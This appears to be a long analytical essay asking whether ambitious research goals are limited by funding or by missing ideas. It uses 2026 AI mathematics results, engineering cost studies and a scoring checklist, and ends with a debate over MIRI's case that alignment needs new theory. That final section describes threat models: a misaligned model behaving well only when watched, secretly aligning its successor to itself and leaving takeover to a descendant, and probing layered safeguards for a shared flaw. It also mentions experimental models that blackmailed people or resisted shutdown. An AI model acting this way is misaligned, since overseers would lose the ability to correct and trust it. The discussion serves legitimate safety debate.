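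An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose reaching some level of accuracy takes the old method C operations and the new method C^0.9. When C is 10^15, the new method is about 32 times as efficient, and when C is 10^23, it is about 200 times as efficient. A laboratory with small computers would undervalue the idea, and a much smaller difference in the exponent could hide the advantage completely.

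If good ideas can be recognized only at large scale, hiring more researchers without buying them more computing power may not help. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers can substitute for computing power, using spending data from four leading AI developers. The data fit the view that they can, but fit the opposite view when Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments have to keep up with the size of the largest models.

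### Mathematics in 2026

Famous mathematical conjectures used to behave like the clearest example of a problem that needs a new idea. The project AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures had stayed open and found that their survival roughly followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. A conjecture therefore had about a 0.6 percent chance of being solved each year, whether it was 10 years old or 100. At that rate, about one problem on a list of 100 would be solved every 20 months.

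djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how many papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. It is also about 100 times the rate that the old half-life implies. The two lists aren't strictly comparable, since people remember conjectures partly because they stay open, but that could hardly produce a hundredfold difference.

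The first large batch of results came on 1 August in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers ten problems that had gone at least a decade without progress on the main question. They range from how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions to a question behind encryption designed to resist quantum computers. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge, at "roughly $2,000". This appears to be the total for all ten, or about $200 each, though the programmer Willison (2026) read it as under $2,000 each. On either reading, it is less than a mathematician's monthly salary. The figure excludes the cost of training the model and the work of the people who helped write up the results.

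A month later the company spent far more on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem, each of which carries a $1 million prize. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful findings between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents proved that the flow can break down, 88 hours after the start. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", more than the prize, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed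 by credit controversy* (2026).

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had said in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" for it, or a new connection found between unrelated areas. He had more recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Professional forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

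People still had a part in this. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been circulating a 900-page draft proof written without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If it holds up, human work without AI produced the same result at about the same time.

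djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI's much larger October release had almost the same share, 21 percent. These figures suggest that AI's strength is not mainly in finding counterexamples, where a single strange object settles the question and patient searching matters more than ideas. The Navier–Stokes result, however, was a construction of that sort.

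### What the failures cost

The price of a success means little without the number of failures. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say in August how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. Some other projects did report that number.

| Project (2026) | Problems tried | New results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | a few hundred dollars per problem |
| OpenAI, August | not given | 10 | roughly $2,000 |
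| OpenAI, September | all open Millennium problems and some others | Navier–Stokes and the problem without viscosity | millions of dollars |
| OpenAI, October | about 4,000 | 372, of which 63% complete | perhaps $100–1,000 per result |

DeepMind's problems came from the hundreds that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes as an informal test for AI systems. In January, another team led by DeepMind had gone through 700 of them and solved four. It also found forgotten solutions to nine more, so some problems that seemed to need new ideas only needed someone to read old papers. If the "few hundred dollars" in May was the price of each attempt, and we take it as $300, the nine solutions found in May cost about $12,000 each.

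*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the estimate of $100 to $1,000 per problem for October, and calls it very rough. It counts about 234 complete solutions, or about 6 percent of the problems OpenAI tried. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or roughly $1,700 to $17,000 for each complete solution. That's many times the original estimate, but still cheap compared with the years of work mathematicians had put into these problems.

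The failures also show that the model mattered more than the budget. In August, the Chinese news site ScienceNet ran a headline saying that Anthropic had tried the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Three months later, Alpöge succeeded with newer internal models. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so they did not need many agents. Navier–Stokes may have needed many, but OpenAI did not try it with 100 agents for comparison. This evidence suggests that no amount of computing time on the models of 2023 would have solved these problems, but it does not measure λ, the exponent for how much extra researchers help.

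P versus NP, which Olah's scale places between Apollo and "impossible", was still open at the end of November. Aaronson was 96 percent confident that P ≠ NP. He had lowered his confidence from 97 to 95 percent when AI refuted a related hypothesis, then raised it when Anthropic and OpenAI proved the algebraic counterpart. Varun Kanade of Oxford says the original problem still needs new mathematical methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

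The algebraic proofs settle a question around which Ketan Mulmuley had built a research program, geometric complexity theory, but neither proof uses that theory. Both appear to avoid one of the known barriers by using diagonalization, a technique from the nineteenth century. A funder can therefore still pay for a search among methods that the barriers don't cover. OpenAI's September run included P versus NP, but moving the agents to Navier–Stokes cut that attempt short, so the run is weak evidence of how hard the problem is for AI.

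### Exact statements and checkable proofs

Mathematics suits this kind of search because failed attempts waste money but do no other harm. Most of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before. The Lean version of the Riemann proof has 17 million lines, probably more Lean than people had ever written. That is too much for any committee to read, but several independent checking programs confirmed it within about a day.

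A reliable check matters more when the success rate is lower. Suppose a company tries 4,000 problems, solves 372, and gets a plausible but wrong proof for each of the others. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof and catches 95 percent of the wrong ones would pass 181 bad proofs, so a third of the accepted results would be false. The reviewer would also have to read all 4,000 proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalogue of Erdős problems, already complains about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read.

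OpenAI had met this difficulty in February, when it attempted ten research problems in a test called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. Experts thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably right, but one that OpenAI had been confident about turned out to be wrong, as dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. The October release was only partly protected against such errors, since 42 percent of its results had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days, which is normal in research mathematics.

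Lean checks the argument, but people have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. Yates (2026) makes this point about the Riemann proof in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. This is usually manageable for a famous problem. The formal statement of an October result that came close to the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long and built on a standard definition, so anyone trained in the subject can inspect it, however long the proof is.

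Writing a formal statement of a problem takes work, and most problems don't have one. The website Left to Solve, where volunteers send AI agents to attack open problems, lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 are in Lean so far. DeepMind's May team restricted itself to Erdős problems that somebody had already put into formal logic, and Bloom had to work out what Erdős meant by some of the vaguer ones. People had to do this cheap, unglamorous work before money could buy proofs.

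### Did the money buy insight?

Some of the results contain ideas that specialists found surprising. In May, for example, OpenAI's model settled the Erdős unit-distance problem using tools from a distant branch of number theory, and mathematicians soon used related techniques on other problems. If money can buy results like this, it can sometimes buy insight.

Many of the ideas came from earlier human work, though. The mathematician Roman Sauer found his own trick in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems he thought could not be further apart, and said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he was stunned. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach that the agents used on Navier–Stokes. The paper on the near-Riemann result presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, though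 it also proves a new one. Tao had allowed for this when he said that a new connection might be enough. An AI system that has read the literature is well placed to find connections, but only if the literature already contains the pieces, and in 1934 it did not contain the physics of fission.

It is also unclear whether a proof nobody understands counts as insight. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems alone. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". For now mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not much about why. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*,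 expects practical uses to follow from the October results once people understand the ideas in them or leave that job to AI as well. A sponsor who needs to build on the reasons behind a result may therefore have to wait, even though the certified answer is already available.

The old claim still holds in a narrower form. Before 2026 nobody could have bought these proofs at any price, because the models did not exist. Companies then spent many billions of dollars on general-use models, and the price of a proof fell to thousands of dollars. So resources did produce the ideas, but only indirectly, and someone funding mathematics in 2015 would not have known to buy graphics chips.

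For the same thing to happen in another field, researchers must be able to specify what counts as a solution before the search begins. They also need a test that reliably rejects wrong answers and is practical to run thousands of times. Cryptography meets both conditions, since an attack on a cipher either works or doesn't, and Anthropic found new weaknesses there in July for about $100,000 in tokens. The goal of an HIV vaccine is also clear, but testing one is slow. An AI system could propose 4,000 vaccines in a week, but the trials to compare them would take longer than anyone's career.

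The models also have to be good at the subject. Williams warns that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, so systems that have it could still struggle to plan a wedding. AI agents already work on alignment tasks that a computer can score. But nobody has written a formal statement of the whole alignment problem that people would accept as the right one, so a proof checker cannot yet verify a solution.

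## Signs that tell the two kinds apart at the start

In hindsight, the Moon landing needed mostly money in 1961, while the war on cancer lacked an idea in 1971. Sponsors had to judge which was missing before they spent anything, and those who promised a cure for cancer by 1976 were wrong. Economists and engineers have since looked for signs that a sponsor could check at the start.

### Three rules for technological fixes

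In December 2008 the policy researcher Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson published an essay in *Nature* about which social problems research can fix quickly. They compared vaccination with teaching children to read, both of which researchers have worked on for a long time. Vaccines have brought great progress against disease, but for reading Sarewitz and Nelson found no "compelling evidence of improved efficacy even over timescales of a century" (quoted in ASU News, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*). They drew three rules from the contrast.

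- The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine works in a badly run health system as well as in a good one, whereas a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school.
- People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
- Research should be improving a standardized technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from folk wisdom and trial more than 200 years ago, and researchers have built on it ever since.

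If a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise sponsors to expect research to produce basic knowledge, with a solution possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure.

Some of the reasoning comes from an earlier paper by Nelson (2002), *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*. He argues that in fields that advance quickly, strong science helps inventors avoid dead ends and test ideas cheaply, for example in wind tunnels and pilot plants. But he thinks a field can also progress steadily with weak science, as long as people can try variations, tell which are better and copy them. Apollo's engineers improved the F-1 engine this way.

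The rules have exceptions. The atomic bomb broke the third one, because in 1942 there was no earlier bomb to improve. *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) gives the example of the electric battery, which Alessandro Volta invented without a theory to explain it or an existing design to start from. The paper concludes that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress, and recommends using them to screen out poor options. In its method, experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a zero on any rule makes the total zero. Multiplying the scores is one way to do this. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their product is only 0.08. However, this method would have ruled out Volta's battery, the paper's own example of an exception.

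The HIV vaccine is a harder case for the three rules. Vaccination as a whole satisfied them in 1984, so a sponsor who applied them would have expected quick success. But the technical core of vaccination depended on imitating natural recovery, which almost never happens with HIV. A sponsor therefore has to ask whether the core works on the particular problem, which is much harder to know in advance.

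Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change. According to Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes*, they concluded that research should concentrate on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. So far this looks like a poor forecast, because solar power has become one of the cheapest sources of electricity while air capture is still expensive and tiny in scale. However, air capture has had far less money, and cheap solar panels had not brought global emissions down by 2025.

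### Counting the unproven steps

The best measurements of how new technology disrupts plans come from chemical plants. In the late 1970s, the estimated cost of synthetic fuel plants kept rising, and the US Department of Energy paid RAND, a research organisation, to find out why by studying "pioneer" plants, the first of their kind. For *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) collected confidential records on 44 plants from 34 companies, with about 400 items of information on each plant.

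Merrow and colleagues had 106 usable cost estimates, covering 40 of the plants. The earliest estimates averaged 49 percent of what the plant eventually cost, and those made during early engineering averaged 78 percent. Companies commonly assumed that a first rough estimate would be within 40 percent of the true cost in either direction. Inflation, strikes, bad weather and new regulations, which managers tended to blame, together explained only about a quarter of the shortfall. Merrow and colleagues removed these effects before they looked for other causes.

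They then tried several measures of how much of a plant was unproven. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the estimated cost as a share of the actual cost, and with the plant's output 7 to 12 months after startup as a share of what its designers intended. A correlation of −1 or +1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Measure | Estimated cost as share of actual | Output as share of design |
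|---|---|---|
| Share of cost in unproven technology | −0.53 | −0.33 |
| Number of unproven steps | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| Unproven steps as share of all steps | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| First commercial use in the US or Canada | −0.30 | −0.53 |
| Share of heat and material flows known from earlier plants | +0.28 | +0.76 |

The number of unproven steps in a plant predicts its output better than the cost of those steps does, because a cheap step that fails can stop the whole plant just as an expensive one can. The nine plants with no unproven steps averaged 94 percent of their intended output, and the rest averaged 66 percent.

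Merrow and colleagues combined the best measures into a formula that accounts for 83 percent of the variation in how far the cost estimates fell short. Suppose a company expects to pay $100 million for each of two six-step plants and has done little design or site work so far. If the first plant uses proven technology and has no trouble with impurities, the formula gives a final cost of about $118 million. If half the cost of the second is for unproven technology, impurities are a fairly serious problem, and the process is still in development, the formula gives about $210 million.

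The 83 percent figure probably overstates how well the formula predicts. Merrow and colleagues chose from a long list of possible measures, then fitted the formula to the same plants they judged it by, and they warn against applying it literally elsewhere. Engineers also rated the trouble with impurities after the plants were finished, when they already knew the results.

For anyone worried about missing ideas, a more serious limit is that the sample includes only plants that were built. RAND had no records of processes that never left the laboratory, so its study is good evidence that unproven steps make a feasible project late and expensive, but no evidence about which projects are infeasible. The Manhattan Project had many unproven steps and cost far more than its early estimate, but it produced a working bomb.

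### Steady cost curves

Another possible sign is a record of steady improvement. The cost of many products follows one of two patterns. Under *Moore's law*, in its general form, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under *Wright's law*, named after an engineer who studied aircraft costs in 1936, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They used data up to a past year to forecast later years, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Both laws did fairly well, with Wright's slightly ahead, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage. But the errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead. For electricity from home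 solar panels, Nagy and colleagues forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

The two laws differ on whether more funding speeds up progress. If the total number of solar panels doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 7 percent a year, and a chart of past prices fits either law. Suppose a government then pays for enough panels to double the total every 18 months. Under Wright's law, the cost starts falling by about 14 percent a year. Under Moore's law, it keeps falling by 7 percent despite the extra spending. Nagy and colleagues could not tell which law is right, because production of nearly everything in their data grew at a steady exponential rate. A smooth curve is therefore evidence that progress will continue if effort keeps growing as before.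 To learn whether more effort would speed it up, someone has to change the effort and observe the result, as the Wellcome Trust did when it doubled its contribution to the genome project in 1998.

Cost curves also have a selection problem. Nagy and colleagues could include only technologies with at least ten years of price and production data, which excluded products that nobody knew how to make. A steady curve suggests that no missing idea is holding up progress at the moment, but a field may lack a curve only because it is young.

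### Parts that depend on each other

Some curves are much steeper than others, and one reason may be how many parts of a design depend on each other. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple model of this. A technology has many components, each with its own cost. At every step, an inventor changes one at random, which changes its cost and the cost of every component that depends on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of the affected components falls.

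After an early phase, the total cost in the model falls in proportion to

t^(−1/(γd))

t is the number of attempts, γ is how hard it is to find a better version of a single component, and d is the number of components that each change affects, including the one the inventor picked. If γ is 1 and every component stands alone, cutting the cost to a tenth takes ten times as many attempts. If each change affects three components, it takes 1,000 times as many, because a random change rarely improves all three together. Money still helps in that case, but it buys much less.

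When one component in the model is tied to many others and the rest are not, that component eventually accounts for most of the cost, and the cost curve stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly. The model includes only random attempts, not ideas, and more attempts would on average have brought the drop sooner. A long stall followed by a breakthrough is therefore weak evidence that a field was limited by missing ideas.

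Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether interactions between parts slow improvement in 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by 3 to 65 percent a year. They searched patents for six words that tend to appear when an inventor describes one part interfering with another, such as a capacitor leaking liquid that could ruin nearby electronics. Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation was 0.56, so the word count accounts for about a third of the variation in improvement rates, which is respectable for such a crude measure.

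Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt reach a similar conclusion about 12 low-carbon technologies. According to IIT Delhi, they attribute faster or slower cost declines to how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customized. A complex technology is hard to test in a laboratory, so every round of improvement takes a long time. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* they add that researchers measure complexity in several ways and need to better understand how these measures differ.

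### A checklist

Five signs follow from this research and from the historical cases. Each is something a sponsor could look for before committing large sums.

1. *A calculation* from known principles and measured numbers puts the goal within reach, as Frisch and Peierls's did for the atomic bomb in 1940.
2. *An agreed measure* of progress exists and already moves when people put in more effort, like the price of reading a base of DNA.
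3. *A division into parts* exists that most experts accept, so that separate teams can work on the parts and recombine them.
4. *A small version* already works.
5. *Several independent routes* lead toward the goal, so that one failure would not end the program.

The table scores 13 starting points on what people knew at the time. A "yes" counts as one point and a "partly" as half a point. A score of three or more predicts that the problem is limited by resources, and a lower score predicts that it is limited by insight. The last column shows which limit turned out to apply.

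| Problem and date | Calculation | Measure | Parts | Small version | Routes | Score | Limited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1933 | no | no | no | no | no | 0 | insight |
| Atomic bomb, 1942 | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | 4.5 | resources |
| Apollo, 1961 | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | 4.5 | resources |
| Human genome, 1990 | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | 4.5 | resources |
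| Cancer cure, 1971 | no | partly | no | yes | yes | 2.5 | insight |
| HIV vaccine, 1984 | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 | insight |
| Fusion power, 1976 | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | 4.5 | unclear |
| Fifth Generation, 1982 | no | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 | insight |
| Powered flight, 1898 | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | 4.5 | insight |
| Quantum computer, 1994 | no | no | no | no | partly | 0.5 | insight |
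| Quantum computer, 1997 | yes | partly | yes | partly | yes | 4 | resources |
| Neural networks, 1990 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 | resources |
| Riemann hypothesis, 2015 | no | no | no | yes | yes | 2 | insight |

For a cancer cure, the "small version" is the set of drug combinations that had begun to cure some children with leukaemia. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is a similar statement about simpler objects, which mathematicians had proved decades before. Apollo scores only "partly" on its parts because NASA had not yet chosen a route to the Moon. Neural networks score three only because there were other ways to make a computer recognize images, most of which later lost out to neural networks.

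Leaving out fusion, the checklist is right in ten cases and wrong in two. Always guessing "insight" would be right in seven. In both errors, the Fifth Generation project and Langley's aircraft, the checklist classed a problem as limited by resources when it lacked an idea. All five problems with low scores did lack an idea, but only five of the seven with high scores were limited by resources. This fits Almudi and colleagues' advice to use such rules to eliminate options.

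Langley's case is the more worrying of the two because he was not close to succeeding, even though he had calculated the lift and engine power he needed and his model had flown. The model carried no pilot, so flying it could not reveal the problem of control. A small version is good evidence only if it includes the hard part, and in 1898 most people thought the hard part was the engine. The Fifth Generation's engineers had a similar problem. They could measure a rise in logical inferences per second, but nobody had shown that faster inference made a computer better at conversation.

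The calculation is the most useful single sign. It alone gives the right answer in ten of the 12 cases, as many as the whole list. The measure is right in eight and the division into parts in seven, not counting the cases marked "partly". The small version and the independent routes are right in six each. Having several routes did not help cancer researchers much in 1971, when nobody knew where any of them led.

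### The experts of 1971

Whoever assigned these scores knew how each program turned out, and that knowledge is hard to set aside. Many capable people in 1971 would have scored cancer much higher. Sidney Farber, whose drugs had produced the first remissions in childhood leukaemia, told the public that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will, money and planning of the Moon program. He had watched a fatal disease become treatable. He could have pointed to survival among children with leukaemia, which had risen with effort, and to a plan for extending drug treatment from one cancer to the next. On his scoring, cancer gets four points, which is enough under the checklist to recommend the crash program.

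An optimist in 1984 could likewise have counted the new hepatitis B vaccine as a small version of an HIV vaccine, which would raise that score to three. With both changes, the checklist is right in eight of 12 cases, one more than always guessing "insight" would get right. Most of its apparent success therefore depends on who does the scoring.

The sample is also very small. Ten correct answers in 12 fresh, randomly chosen cases would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent. These cases are weaker evidence than that, because the same histories suggested the signs, two of the problems appear twice, and people mostly remember programs that succeeded or failed spectacularly. The calculation looks like the best of the five signs partly because, when five signs are tested on 12 cases, one will score highest even by chance.

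One reason to still give the calculation more weight is that enthusiasm affects it less. Farber and his critics could disagree about whether a few cured children counted as a small version of a general cure. But neither side could show by calculation that more drugs or larger doses would cure lung cancer, because nobody knew what made a cell cancerous. Spiegelman was complaining about this gap when he said the country was attempting a Moon landing without Newton's laws, and he said it while there was still time to act on it.

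A sponsor can reduce the effect of hindsight and enthusiasm by asking supporters and opponents to fill in the checklist separately, in writing, before committing the money. Where their answers differ, it helps to ask what they disagree about and whether a pilot project could settle it. In 1942, experts disagreed about a known process for making plutonium, and a pilot plant could settle the matter. In 1971, the two sides disagreed about whether anyone understood cancer, which no pilot project could have settled by 1976.

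## The argument that alignment waits on missing ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that alignment is limited by missing ideas. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building *superintelligence* with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Superintelligence means AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the same view, puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments act soon.

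Their argument has four premises. Methods that work on today's models may fail on systems more capable than their overseers. The decisive test may come only once, so developers can't rely on trial and error to find the failures. Succeeding without trial and error requires concepts about minds and goals that nobody has yet. A few people develop such concepts over long periods, and a bigger budget would do little to speed up their work.

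The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has only a 41 percent chance.

### Supervising a smarter system

Developers shape today's models partly by having people rate answers, then training the models to produce answers people would rate highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. MIRI expects it to break down once a system proposes plans or inventions that people can't follow. OpenAI took a similar view in July 2023, when it set up a team to align superintelligence (disbanded ten months later) and wrote that "we need new scientific and technical breakthroughs".

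MIRI also doubts that training instils the intended goal even when people can judge the answers. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, among other things that used to go along with reproducing. They later invented junk food, which satisfies that craving without helping them reproduce. A model could likewise acquire goals that match its developers' wishes only in the circumstances its training covered.

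Dearnaley draws a more hopeful lesson from evolution. People who understand that brain chemistry makes them love their families usually still love them, so a simple mechanism can motivate a mind clever enough to understand it. But Dearnaley concedes MIRI's point by admitting to being loyal to the feelings evolution produced and only weakly loyal to reproduction.

A more practical objection is that nobody needs to supervise a vastly smarter system directly. In a comment on Hubinger's essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a critic named Adrià proposes that people align one model, use it to help supervise a slightly smarter one, and repeat. Adrià's evidence includes an experiment with AI models from around 2022, in which non-experts working with an AI assistant answered test questions better than the non-experts or the assistant did alone.

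A commenter who had worked on a follow-up replied that the people and the models probably just had different strengths. In one transcript, the assistant answered a question about a story, the person asked for the supporting passage, and the passage supported a different answer. The person caught the mistake because they were the better reader. The experiment is encouraging for models with gaps that people can fill, but it provides little evidence about a system that is better than its supervisors at everything.

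### A test that comes only once

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, describes a country that is considering making a man called Bob its dictator. It could first try him out as mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, so his good behaviour there would show little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI that is too weak to overpower anyone is safe to test, but its weakness also makes the test uninformative. Developers could trick a weak AI into thinking it had a chance to take over, but this would only test AIs gullible enough to be fooled.

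Yudkowsky's other comparisons come from engineering. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) describes how NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that engineers could correct faults after launch. In November 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

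NASA lost the $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapour had probably leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew all the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce those conditions. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well and are attempting a much bigger jump.

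Most critics accept that some moment will be decisive, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about how much people can learn beforehand. A commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that Yudkowsky often confuses having one critical try with being unable to learn anything from earlier failures. Yudkowsky says he has never believed that people can learn nothing from earlier failures, or wanted to solve everything by pure theory.

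Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, describes the remaining disagreement. Each level of AI capability carries some risk of irreversible catastrophe, and Marks expects research on weaker systems to reduce that risk substantially. Suppose there are ten such levels before AI systems can be trusted to manage the rest. Humanity's chance of getting through all ten is about 90 percent if the risk at each level is 1 percent, but about 35 percent if it is 10 percent.

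We can't tell from the Mars Observer which figure is closer to the truth for AI. In the discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a critic observes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky has a good reason to expect AI to work less reliably in new conditions, because a capable system can behave differently when it knows it is safe to do so. That makes failure plausible, but it doesn't establish how likely failure is.

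Adrià thinks developers will get many tries, because no single new model could take over the world. Hubinger replies that a misaligned model wouldn't need to. Developers will probably use it to help design the next model, and it could secretly align that model to itself. It could then leave the takeover to a more capable descendant. He also worries that the capability gap between successive models will grow, which would make each new model harder to align than the last.

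A commenter who had worked on an index of AI capabilities disputes that the margin is growing. On that index, and in ratings based on which model's answers people prefer, models were improving at a steady rate. Whether the margin grows depends partly on the units. If the longest task a model can do goes from one hour to two and then to four, the gap grows in hours, but each model still handles tasks twice as long as the last one could. Nobody has shown which measure tracks how hard models are to supervise.

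### Whether a theory is missing

Engineers do sometimes get a new device right the first time. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the complete weapon, because physicists could calculate how it would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment needs a comparable theory, one that predicts from a model's training and internal workings what it would do if it really could take over. MIRI says the field is "nowhere near" having one. Another page of the book's supplement, *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, adds that nobody has worked out exactly why models in experiments have blackmailed people or resisted shutdown, even though researchers can study those models directly.

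Yudkowsky argues that careful engineering can't substitute for missing ideas, because it starts from a design that should work according to known science. He imagines asking an aerospace engineer to use NASA's methods to make a contagious virus that stops people ageing. The engineer couldn't begin, since nobody knows what such a virus would look like. Similarly, sponsors of a crash program for cancer in 1971 lacked a calculation that might have dissuaded them.

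Even a successful theory can fail outside the range where people have tested it. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, aliens offer Earth great wealth if it completes an interstellar delivery, but will destroy it if it tries and fails. Scientists relying on Newton's laws would have extensive evidence that they were ready, but they would fail because those laws break down near the speed of light. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Newton's laws were still good enough to reach the Moon, however, and the example doesn't establish how far a superintelligence would be from the systems researchers can study.

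Some critics think the necessary ideas already exist. The review *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, which abbreviates the book's title, expresses about 75 percent confidence that we have the ideas needed to reach moderately superhuman AI safely. On this view, AI safety is roughly where AI capabilities were between 2000 and 2010, when researchers knew well over half of the basic ideas but lacked the evidence to tell which were best.

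The reviewer compares alignment to raising an army that won't stage a coup. In the reviewer's view, it is fairly clear why soldiers sometimes disobey, and the hard part is checking that their training will hold in a situation they have never faced. A commenter objects that this assumes the answer, because anyone who can reliably make soldiers obey legal orders and refuse illegal ones has already solved the problem of controlling intelligent beings. In addition, the 75 percent figure applies to moderately superhuman systems, a lower target than the one MIRI has in mind.

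At least one idea that seemed to be missing turned out to be unnecessary. Alignment researchers used to worry about how anyone could write down human values precisely enough for a machine. Dearnaley notes that language models learned to answer questions about those values from ordinary text, without anyone writing a definition. Yudkowsky responds that a superintelligence would understand human values in any case, and that the difficulty is getting it to care about them. His point is fair, but the episode still counts against confident claims about which theories alignment will need.

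### Layers of precautions

Dearnaley also doubts that researchers should wait for one discovery, and expects AI safety to resemble aviation more than cryptography. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers add one precaution after another, study the failures and fix the weaknesses until the system is safe enough. Cryptography is the exception, because a single idea can decide whether a system is secure.

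Layering safeguards helps much less when they share a flaw. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, together they miss only one in 1,000. But if all three also share a flaw that lets 5 percent of dangerous actions through, together they miss about 5.1 percent, and a fourth safeguard with the same flaw would barely help. A misaligned AI might search for such a flaw, as code-breakers do, whereas metal fatigue involves no search. This is the main reason to think alignment could be more like cryptography than Dearnaley expects.

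In cryptography, too, more precautions could not replace a missing idea. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key by some secure route. Governments could hire more couriers and guard them better, but strangers could not agree on a key over an open line until mathematicians found a method.

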